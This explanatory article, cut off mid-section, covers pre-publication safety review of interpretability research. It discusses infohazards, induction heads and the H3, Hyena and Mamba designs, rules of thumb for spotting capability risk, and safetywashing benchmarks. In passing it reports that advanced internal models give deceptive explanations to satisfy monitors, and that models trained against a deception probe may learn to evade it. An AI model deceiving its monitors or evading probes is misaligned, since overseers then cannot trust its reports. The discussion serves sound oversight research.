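# Deciding whether an interpretability result is safe to publish

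## What does a safety review of an interpretability result decide?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. The field exists because developers train language models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They feed large amounts of text through a network of artificial neurons and adjust billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but they cannot tell from those numbers why it works. Interpretability findings can help developers find faults in a model before it does damage. They may also help other people build more powerful models, misuse existing ones or get round developers' checks on them.

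A pre-publication review is a check on whether a lab should share a result, and in what form. The concern is information hazards, or infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spreads. No lab has published a detailed checklist for interpretability, so much of what such a review should involve is still being proposed and debated.

### A simple example

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised that answer from its training text, or it could have combined two facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that patterns of activity representing "Dallas is in Texas" came first inside the model and connected to a separate pattern for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When the researchers replaced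 the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model combined two facts, because a memorised answer should not have depended on the Texas pattern.

Anthropic concedes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of the tools. A person also needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

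The patterns in the example are features, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept. A feature usually involves many neurons, each of which can take part in many features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

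Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the model's internal activity. The SAE must reconstruct that activity while keeping most of its own units off, which pushes each unit towards representing a single concept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model this way, and that even a small model may have a billion or more.

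A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as dishonesty, from a model's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains the simplest kind. Researchers record the activity while the model processes text about cats, then average the recordings. If later activity points in the same direction as the average, they treat it as a sign of cats. The probe depends on the recordings, so it may miss cats in contexts that nobody thought to include.

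Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs, as the researchers did when they swapped Texas for California. Anthropic also amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.

### The things a lab may want to release

"Publishing a result" can mean several things, and Anthropic did most of them with the Dallas work. In March 2025 it published two papers, one on the method and one on what the method had shown about Claude. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of the software and a web page where anyone could try it. The software runs on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

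| Kind of thing | In the Dallas case | What a user still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: knowledge that people can share in words | Claude reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas" | Nothing |
| Method: a procedure that others can follow | The paper on tracing a model's internal steps | Engineering skill, computing power, access to a model's internals |
| Code | The open-source library | A supported model, hardware and some expertise |
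| Trained tool weights | Networks from the GemmaScope project, close relatives of SAEs, that split the activity of Google's Gemma model into features | The matching model and code to run both |
| Hosted service | The interface on the website Neuronpedia | A browser and a prompt |

Code, trained weights and hosted services are tools that let other people inspect or change a model's internals. The finding about Dallas gives an outsider no control over Claude, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, but the library lets users change the values of features in a model on their own computer and watch the output change. A reviewer can therefore clear a paper but hold back its code, or clear a hosted service that the lab can switch off. A general insight into how networks learn can still be riskier than a tool that is easier to use, because the insight might fit into a paragraph and a competent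 engineer who reads it needs no tool from the lab.

### How safety review differs from other reviews

Labs check their publications for other reasons too, and approval on one count says little about the others.

A reviewer who checks accuracy wants to know whether the result is true, and can do much of that work after release. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a long survey by researchers from many institutions, circulated as a preprint from January 2025 and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal that September. Anthropic's interpretability team puts much of its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, having turned to that format when Distill, the online journal it would earlier have used, went on hiatus. If a paper of this kind contains a mistake, its authors can correct it. A safety reviewer has a different problem, since most of the feared harms come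 from results that are correct. (Detection is an exception: a lab that relies on a faulty lie detector may release a model it should have kept back.)

Legal reviewers look at licences, contracts, privacy and the like. A release can satisfy all of them and still be dangerous.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations of a model's decisions. If an interpretability team found a way to make models much cheaper to run, the company's commercial staff would want to keep it from competitors to protect the company. A safety reviewer might also want to withhold it, but to protect the public, because it would speed up the whole industry. If the lab doesn't record which reason decided the matter, it will find it hard to show later that its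 safety reviews were about safety.

### The case for publishing

The fullest early treatment of the question is *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), two researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They start with the benefits of publishing, arguing that alignment is probably hard and will need many people to coordinate their work and combine different approaches, which is much more difficult when the work is private. The Dallas research illustrates these benefits, since Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later replicated and extended it.

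Publication also reaches people who don't see privately shared documents, especially newcomers. It gives researchers and their organisations legitimacy. Newcomers get noticed, academics get the papers their careers depend on, and organisations have something to show funders. Publication also makes the field grow, because people who had never heard of interpretability come across it at conferences.

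The last benefit on their list is criticism. Authors take more care when they expect readers, and readers find what the authors missed. For example, researchers often cited a neuron in an image-recognition network that fired both for foxes' faces and for the fronts of cars as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Arora, Wu and colleagues had meanwhile found that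 one common type of ordinary neuron describes a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, which weakens one of the reasons for building SAEs. Arguing over a premise that much of the field had accepted requires evidence that outsiders can examine.

Hobbhahn and Chan think publication is good as long as it does not advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, more than it advances alignment, though they admit that this is often hard to predict. They also concede that most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that the other benefits are vaguer or personal, like citations. This is a stronger reason to share a result with those researchers than to share it with everyone.

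Readers of their post disagreed about growth in particular. One commenter pointed out that very few people work on interpretability and very many on capabilities, so publishing should help the smaller group catch up. Another, who has students at the University of Melbourne, said that academics will publish something anyway, and that interpretability is a better choice than the alternatives. A third warned that if the prestige comes from people who build more capable systems, they will give most of it to work that helps them do so. Much depends on who uses the published work, which can differ from one result to the next.

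In April 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He said AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but a reliable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems in very advanced models, was probably five to ten years off. He wanted the whole scientific community to work on interpretability, including academics, independent researchers and Anthropic's competitors. People outside a lab can hardly build on work they have not seen, so his argument favours publishing.

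The concern has since become more pressing. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* (2026) relays accounts from inside the two companies that their most advanced internal models give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. If a model's explanations of its reasoning are unreliable, developers have more need to check them against the model's internals. Amodei has also proposed a broader remedy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed using some of the time gained for interpretability, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

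In the race between interpretability and capabilities, relative speed matters most to a reviewer. A published result that speeds up interpretability but not capabilities narrows the gap, while one that speeds up both equally may not, however good the science is.

### Three possible harms, and why review comes first

The review weighs the benefits against three kinds of harm. A result may speed up the development of more capable models, because people who understand a system better usually find it easier to improve, though how often this has happened is in dispute. It may make misuse easier, because a method that suppresses a harmful behavior can usually also strengthen it. TIME reported in *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* (2024) that Anthropic's researchers could make Claude write code with a security flaw by stimulating a feature for unsafe code, and harmless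 code by suppressing it. A result may also weaken detection, because developers who know how a test for deception works can train their models to pass it while the models still deceive in ways it does not cover.

A safety review has to weigh these harms before release because nobody can reliably take a publication back. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that readers may have downloaded the post and that web archives keep copies. Even if the authors removed every copy, they note, someone could rebuild the method from memory. They add that future AI models may also read the post, and that no filter meant to prevent this is likely to be perfect.

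A decision to withhold is easier to reverse than a decision to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the company began releasing larger versions that May and released the whole model in November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. Delay achieves little when others can easily replicate the work, which is why the engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that a staged release was not particularly useful. If Amodei is right about the race, delay also does harm, because other researchers must work without the result in the meantime.

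Hobbhahn and Chan think that most findings change very little and a few change a great deal, so a small number of publishing decisions will account for most of the impact. A lab that has published five minor results without harm has therefore learned almost nothing about whether a major one would be safe to publish.

Some researchers would move the decision earlier still. In a comment included in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, and Nanda took a similar view there. A team that considers whether a result would be safe to publish when it chooses a project can still change course easily. But it does not yet know what it will find, so it will have to consider this again once it has a draft.

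## Has published interpretability work made AI more capable?

Published interpretability work has influenced the design of several AI models. Showing that this made AI more capable is much harder, because the designers also drew on other ideas and might have reached the same designs anyway.

### Three routes to a more capable model

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability could raise capabilities.

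One way interpretability work could make AI more capable is through direct insight, where researchers change a network to make it easier to understand and find that it also works better. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt that had achieved this. Their closest example was a more interpretable network that performed about as well as before. Stephen Casper added that methods for making networks interpretable usually make them worse at their task, though he noted exceptions such as tools for editing models.

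Interpretability findings can also give ideas to people who work on capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two recent papers that cited Anthropic's work on "induction heads" as a core motivation, and the papers' authors had confirmed this.

Interpretability tools might also help developers iterate faster. If a tool could reliably show whether a model had learned a concept it was being trained to use, developers could abandon a failed attempt sooner and try something else.

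Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most past advances had come from high-level ideas combined with trial and error. They believed that, apart from the two papers, very few gains had depended on studying what happens inside a particular network.

### What Anthropic found in 2022

Most language models are Transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, attention draws in information from earlier tokens, and many small units called attention heads do this in parallel.

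Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. In tests on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models that had formed induction heads became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions.

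The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token. The induction head then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and makes the model more likely to output that token next.

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, may also explain in-context learning, a much more valuable ability. Language models predict text better the more of it they have already processed, which is why a user can teach a model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, over 75% of this ability appeared in a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window.

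To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the team removed them from small models. In the simplest ones, almost all in-context learning disappeared. The team also altered the architecture to let each token's "key", which attention heads use to search, mix with the key of the token before. They called this a "smeared key". A single-layer Transformer normally can't form induction heads, but with smeared keys it could, and it also began to learn from context. For large models the team had only correlations, and it described its overall case as preliminary and indirect.

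### How the designers of H3 and Hyena used it

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State space models (SSMs) instead carry forward a summary of fixed size, so the compute they need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, however, they were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two toy tasks to find out what state space models (SSMs) lacked, citing the induction-heads paper for the idea that such tasks underlie in-context learning. In one, the model must output the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the other, associative recall, the model is given key-value pairs and then a repeated key, and must output that key's value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. A two-layer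 Transformer scored 100% on both tasks. Two existing SSMs scored 35.6% and 6.8% on the marker task, and 86% and 78% on associative recall.

Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs were bad at storing a token that follows a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence. To do both, they designed a new layer, H3, which contains two SSMs. In the example above, the first SSM registers that "a" has just appeared, which allows the next token, 2, to pass into the second, where it stays for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the layer releases the 2. H3 scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on associative recall.

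The researchers then trained models of about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on ordinary web text. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| S4D, an existing SSM | 24.9 |
| GSS, an existing SSM | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
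| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 predicted text almost as well as a Transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than the Transformer. Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, also predicted text better than Transformers of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

A few months later, in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, including Fu and Dao, tried to do without the remaining attention layers. They made the toy tasks harder by using longer sequences and more possible tokens, and added other tasks such as counting. They described the set as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's computation step by step.

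In their announcement of Hyena, Poli and colleagues wrote that each toy task took at most a few minutes on common hardware, and the paper found that designs ranked in the same order on these tasks as on real text. A team could therefore reject a weak design without a long training run. Anthropic's finding had given the designers a motivation and, through these tasks, also helped them iterate faster.

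At 355 million parameters, Hyena almost matched a GPT-style Transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) and took about 20% less computation to train. The saving was negligible in a smaller pair of models. Hyena ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it was no faster on inputs shorter than about 4,000.

### What became of the two designs

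The H3 and Hyena results looked less impressive by the end of 2023. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models to compare such designs with attention. The team included Poli and Christopher Ré, a senior author of both the H3 and Hyena papers. They used a stronger Transformer, with newer components, and both designs did worse than it. At around 360 million parameters, the Transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, Hyena 10.07 and H3 10.38.

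On average across the designs, 82% of the gap came from recall, the ability that the toy tasks were supposed to test. For example, a model that has read "Hakuna Matata means no worries" should be able to complete the phrase when it comes up again. On cases like this, a Transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

The toy tasks had been too easy. They required one recall per sequence, at a fixed position and from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls over varying distances. Designs that got perfect scores on the toy tasks could still fail in practice. The team wrote a harder test and found that adding a little attention at the points where text repeated closed almost all of the gap.

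In the same month, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presented a successor that combined H3's design with another standard component in a single block. Its main new idea was selection, in which the model uses each incoming token to determine what to keep in its summary and what to discard. Gu and Dao took the intuition for this from two toy tasks, one of which was the induction-heads task. They reported that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched Transformers twice its size and that Mamba generated text five times as fast as comparable Transformers. H3 and Hyena had fallen short, but part of H3's design and the practice of testing on induction carried over to Mamba, which performed better.

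### Would it have happened anyway?

A citation shows that the designers had read the induction-heads paper. It doesn't show that they needed it.

Poli and colleagues wrote that Hyena "would not have been possible without" advances in three areas: research on the inner workings of Transformers, earlier models for long sequences, and new ways of constructing filters, the mathematical operations that Hyena applies across a text. People tend to be generous in acknowledgements, though, and this statement doesn't show how much each area contributed.

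The toy tasks, at least, did not depend on Anthropic. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to work from 1969, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for their version. The induction-heads research gave reason to think the task mattered for modern language models, and according to Arora and colleagues, this is why designers took it up.

The table above roughly shows how much the new H3 layer contributed. The H3 hybrid beat the Transformer by 1.0 point of perplexity, but a hybrid made from the older GSS design beat it by 0.8, so most of the H3 hybrid's gain was available without H3. The layer mattered much more in models without attention, where it beat GSS by 3.0 points. Nobody knows how much of that improvement the designers would have found by trial and error.

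Interpretability contributed even less to the speed gains. SSMs generate text quickly because they don't keep going back over the whole input. Fu and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that trains any SSM faster on graphics chips. Hyena is fast on long inputs because its filters need far fewer operations than attention does.

Anthropic's smeared key may also have influenced later models. Hyena applies short filters that mix each token with its neighbours, and Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* that this resembles Anthropic's change. They add that the team behind RWKV, another alternative to attention, did something similar, and that models without attention are worse at in-context learning if they lack such mixing. They don't say that anyone copied the idea. Anthropic had smeared the keys to test a hypothesis about how models learn, so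 a reviewer at the time could easily have missed that the change might improve other people's models.

The evidence suggests that the paper by Olsson and colleagues helped H3's designers decide what to test and saved them some time. The time saved may have been short, because H3 appeared nine months later and many groups were already trying to replace attention. Olsson and colleagues had only correlations for large models, but their plausible account of what makes Transformers good was enough for the designers to base tests on.

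### Attention sinks and other cases

Some researchers think interpretability deserves more credit than this. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to people who doubt that the field has led to improvements. His examples go back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to show which parts of an image a network was relying on and used it to find a better image classifier. That is a case of faster iteration, and the method's inventors made the improvement themselves. Potts also counts H3 as a success, though someone worried about capabilities would see it as a warning.

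Potts's broadest claim is that long and widespread study of attention and related oddities, such as outliers and attention sinks, has produced "numerous fundamental improvements". Outliers are the few numbers inside a Transformer that are far larger than the rest. They make it harder to shrink a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Attention sinks are tokens that receive a large share of the attention while contributing little to the meaning. The first token in a text is often one. A model can break down if developers save memory by discarding a sink.

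He gives no measurements for these improvements, and he concedes that much of the analysis may have been informal, guided by intuition and rough experiments. He still calls it interpretability, and it does involve looking inside models to explain what they do. But if ordinary engineers make such discoveries in their normal work, an interpretability lab that withheld a similar discovery might not delay others much in finding it.

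Potts traces one improvement from analysis to widespread use. A Transformer must represent the order of its tokens. Early versions gave every position its own label, which worked badly as texts got longer. Potts says that researchers identified the problem, studied what Transformers had learned about position, and developed schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. He doesn't name a scheme, but rotary embeddings, which let attention depend on the distance between two tokens, fit his description. Meta's Llama models use them, and Arora and colleagues used them in the Transformer that outperformed H3 and Hyena.

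The improvement in position schemes spread much further than H3 did, and its lasting benefit is clearer, but its link with interpretability is looser. Potts himself says only that interpretability "in a broad sense" guided the research. H3 clearly drew on a particular interpretability paper, though its lasting benefit is doubtful.

Potts uses position schemes to answer a more general objection, the "Bitter Lesson" of computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that simple methods with more computing power always end up beating systems people carefully design around their own knowledge. If so, most designs inspired by interpretability will lose their advantage as models grow, and publishing the findings behind them will do little lasting harm. Potts replies that a finding may just reveal an obstacle to growth, as it did with position labels, without leading to an elaborate design. Removing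 such an obstacle, he argues, helps more as models get bigger.

He had an incentive to list many successes, since he was defending his field in a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. Even so, he ended by urging interpretability researchers to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models. None of his examples includes a measured gain in a leading company's latest models.

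### How much a quiet record can tell

Interpretability work has contributed little to capabilities so far, but Hobbhahn and Chan warn that this may change. They suspect that better tools will help both safety and capabilities, and that interpretability may have contributed so little only because it lagged too far behind the models it studied.

An alignment researcher identified only as Lucius put this more strongly in a comment included in the post. Lucius thought the field had "barely figured out the first thing" about the inside of networks, and that detecting deception properly might require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Lucius expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because developers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and there was little sign that these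 were close to the best possible.

Neel Nanda, a main contributor to the induction-heads paper, agreed that interpretability had done little for capabilities or alignment because researchers weren't yet good at it. He named induction heads as an example of the direct effects worth worrying about, but thought trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse the field.

These comments date from 2023, before Anthropic traced how Claude works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tools have improved since then, so their past weakness is less reassuring now. We would also expect few capability gains so far whether interpretability is harmless or merely immature, and we could only tell which is true by seeing what happens once the tools are strong.

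The public record is also incomplete. H3 and Hyena are easy to study because academics designed them and said where their ideas came from. A company that used an unpublished finding to improve its own model would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued, without direct evidence, about whether this happens at Anthropic. One guessed that its interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities. Another said they would be surprised by that and thought the team probably chose its own research directions.

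Readers also disagreed about whether interpretability work makes people better engineers. Machine learning courses often use the work of Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and one reader took this as a sign that it does. Another proposed an even-odds bet that if someone asked good engineers for the ten best things to read, none of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten most mentioned. The first reader wanted odds of two to one. A search through citations would miss this kind of influence, because a paper on a new architecture wouldn't cite something that had such a diffuse effect on it.

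Even a well-documented case takes time to judge. One commenter expected that people would often learn only years after publication what an insight had made possible. The induction-heads paper came out in March 2022, but researchers didn't show where H3 and Hyena fell short until December 2023, when Mamba also appeared. A reviewer looking back after a year would have known about two promising designs, but not that both had a serious weakness or that a stronger design would follow.

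## How can a reviewer tell whether a result will speed up AI development?

Researchers have proposed several tests for this, mostly as rules of thumb in online posts from 2023. To see how they differ, imagine that a lab's interpretability team submits two papers for review.

One paper presents a probe for deception, trained on a model's internal activity when it lied and when it told the truth. The other paper gives a new account of superposition, the overlap that lets a model store more concepts than it has neurons. SAEs can already separate many of the overlapping concepts, but the imagined paper also explains which concepts share neurons and why they don't interfere with one another more.

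### Rules of thumb

Neel Nanda proposed the narrowest test in a comment included in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to our understanding of models. The probe passes because knowing that a model is lying doesn't make it better at mathematics or cheaper to train. The superposition paper also passes, even if it would help capabilities researchers a great deal, because it would do so by improving their understanding of models. Superposition is one of the field's biggest open problems, and Nanda thinks understanding it better is well worth whatever help that gives to capabilities.

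The question mainly helps a reviewer spot results like a trick for faster training that a team finds by accident. A reviewer who took it literally would have cleared the induction-heads paper, which helped H3's designers by explaining something about Transformers. But Nanda named that finding as an example of the direct effects worth worrying about, so a reviewer can't rely on the question alone.

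Hobbhahn and Chan sort results by type. They consider foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in how developers design or train networks. Detection methods such as probing seem less risky to them. They see the least risk in papers that add evidence for something already known, for example by describing one more circuit (a group of parts inside a network that together perform a task).

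By this ranking, the probe is fairly safe and the superposition paper is not. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that a breakthrough on superposition could cut the computation Transformers need by a factor of ten, though they add that much depends on the kind of breakthrough. A better method for separating the concepts in a trained model, as SAEs do, is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into Transformers that lets people decode overlapping concepts throughout the network. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of advance a superposition paper makes before rating it.

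The ranking can also mislead, so it is safer to rate a paper by its broadest claim than by the object it studies. Induction heads work as a circuit of two attention heads, so a reviewer in 2022 might have treated the paper on them as just another circuit study. Designers took an interest because Olsson and colleagues also argued that the circuit explains in-context learning.

Another proposal judges a result by what people can do with it. It counts a result as dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train, or if it shows more clearly how a model works but gives no reliable way to change that. In the second case, developers may get more capability from the model without gaining more control over it. The proposal counts results that people use to steer a model as less dangerous.

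The probe describes a model without offering a way to control it, so this rule counts it as dangerous, which is the opposite of Hobbhahn and Chan's verdict. Most interpretability findings also lack a way to control the model, so the rule condemns most of the field and hardly helps a reviewer choose between papers. The part about training costs is more useful because it separates the superposition paper, which might lower them, from the probe, which doesn't affect them. The superposition paper might also improve steering by letting people find and adjust concepts more precisely. The rule counts that in the paper's favour, though people can also misuse steering.

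Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, think it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, since developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it plan better. They also prefer explanations for humans to explanations that an AI could use to improve itself. And they consider general results riskier than detailed studies of one model, such as Nanda's analysis of how a small network does modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times.

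Generality is the easiest of these criteria to apply. A team usually has to train a new probe for each model, while an account of superposition would apply to almost any network. The distinction between human and AI readers is less clear than it was in 2023, because AI models now design and interpret AI experiments. Anything a lab publishes for people is also available to those models.

Stephen Casper suggested that it may be especially important to publish the many interpretability methods that reduce a network's performance. Developers who care only about capabilities have little reason to adopt them. This doesn't settle either example. A probe doesn't reduce performance, because it reads a model's activity without changing the model. Someone might use the superposition paper to build a network that gives each concept its own neurons, which would be easier to read but would probably hold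 fewer concepts, or to build one that packs concepts in more tightly. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect that if an architecture is both efficient and interpretable, people will soon modify it by trial and error in ways that make it harder to interpret.

### How soon would others find it?

A result that is useful to capabilities researchers may still do little harm if someone else is about to publish it. Suppose a paper would make training 10% cheaper for everyone, and another group would publish the same idea six months later. Publishing now gives the world six extra months of cheaper training, plus whatever people build with the savings. If nobody else would have found the idea for five years, the same paper does about ten times as much to speed up development.

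Many groups could build the deception probe in a few weeks, given an open-weight model and some examples of lies. It is harder to estimate how soon another group would find the superposition paper's result. Many researchers are working on the problem, which suggests that someone will solve it, but they have been working on it for years without a full answer. A reviewer should also ask what another group would do with the result if it got there first. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models may keep it secret, so its discovery wouldn't help other developers.

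AI may be shortening these delays. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing power AI models need to match a human expert's score on research tasks when the models choose the experiments. By that measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such acceleration, so it is unclear how much faster they will find new ideas. If they do find ideas faster, withholding a result will gain less time.

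Readers of Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether anyone can make such judgements. One thought researchers should hold a result back only if they have a specific reason to think it would advance capabilities. In nuclear physics, this reader argued, it made sense to keep quiet about a material that could help make a bomb, but not to stop publishing physics because some of it might. Another doubted that people could pick out the risky insights in advance. This reader wrote that quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into one branch for bombs and another for reactors, and that the theory of neural networks may not divide into alignment and capabilities either.

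Requiring a specific reason works well for the probe, because a reviewer can list its likely uses and check them. It is riskier for the superposition paper, because someone other than the discoverer often finds the use for a foundational insight, as happened with induction heads and H3.

### Measuring the effect of a method

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. The team trains two models with the same data and computing power but uses the new method in only one. It then checks whether that model does better on general benchmarks, runs faster, or reaches the same score with less computing power. The team can express the saving as a multiplier, as Sherburn does for researchers. A method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given score has a multiplier of two.

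The probe is easy to test this way. The team could penalise a model during training whenever the probe detects a lie, and see whether the model also improves at mathematics or coding. Nanda expects that using interpretability to guide training on human feedback could easily boost capabilities as well as alignment. A probe that is harmless as a detector may therefore be less harmless as part of a training method, and the reviewer should test both uses. (Training against a probe may also teach the model to evade it, which is a separate risk.)

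The superposition paper contains no method to switch on, so the team would have to design a new network based on the paper before it could run the experiment. If that network were no better than existing ones, the team would learn that its own design had failed, but another group might design a better one. The experiment is least informative for the foundational insights that Hobbhahn and Chan consider most dangerous.

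The size of the test models matters too. Hyena saved almost no computation in the smaller models, so a test on only those models might have missed the saving. Toy tasks, by contrast, made H3 and Hyena look better than they were.

To test whether a result improves capabilities, a lab has to try to improve capabilities with it. If the attempt succeeds, the lab has a method for making a better model and a commercial reason to use it, so it needs to decide before testing who will see a positive result.

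### Does a safety score track capability?

Teams often present a result as safety research because it raises a score on a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to check whether such a benchmark measures anything distinct from general capability. The term "safetywashing" here means passing off capability improvements as safety advances.

They began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled every column to the same average and spread so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units.

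Next they reduced each row to a single capabilities score, a weighted total of the model's 12 results. They chose the weights to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights (the "first principal component"), then the score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. Among 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a model that is good at one of these benchmarks is usually good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored -7.56.

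Finally, they ran the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares how the models rank on each. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and close to zero if they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

Ren and colleagues applied this to two benchmarks that developers commonly use to measure alignment with human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades 80 multi-turn conversations.

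| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SAT and ACT mathematics, two American college admission tests | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench and the capabilities score | 78.7% |
| Two capability benchmarks, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena and the capabilities score | 62.1% |

They treat correlations below 40% as low. MT-Bench correlated more closely with general capability than typical capability benchmarks do with each other. Scores on both benchmarks also correlated with the computing power used to train a model, at 79.8% and 61.5%. For most models, the team knew the computing power or could estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A developer could raise either score by training a bigger model and call the result progress on alignment.

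The paper also counts against relying on rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues describe the usual argument for treating alignment research as separate from capabilities research, which is that alignment concerns what a model aims at, not what it can do. Critics reply that people prefer cleverer assistants, so training a model to please them makes it cleverer. Both arguments sound reasonable, but the correlations supported the critics, at least for these two benchmarks. The team concluded that people should measure whether a safety benchmark is independent of capability, because this is hard to predict. The rules of thumb for interpretability rest on similar arguments, and nobody has checked them against data in this way.

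The method has limited use in a publication review because it assesses benchmarks rather than findings. Suppose the team with the deception probe reports that newer models score better on a test of honesty, and presents this as progress. A correlation between those scores and general capability could show that the test mostly reflects capability. It could not show whether using the probe would make a model more capable, because none of the models compared used the probe. A low correlation wouldn't rule out a capability gain either, since a new training method might improve both a model's honesty and its mathematics, even if the two had been unrelated in earlier models. The superposition paper has no safety score, so the method can't be applied to it.

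A reviewer could still use the capabilities score in the training experiment to compare models trained with and without the new method. A single score based on a dozen benchmarks gives the team less room to pick the benchmark that suits it. The lab would need to rebuild the score with current models and harder benchmarks, since the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

### How well experts judge research

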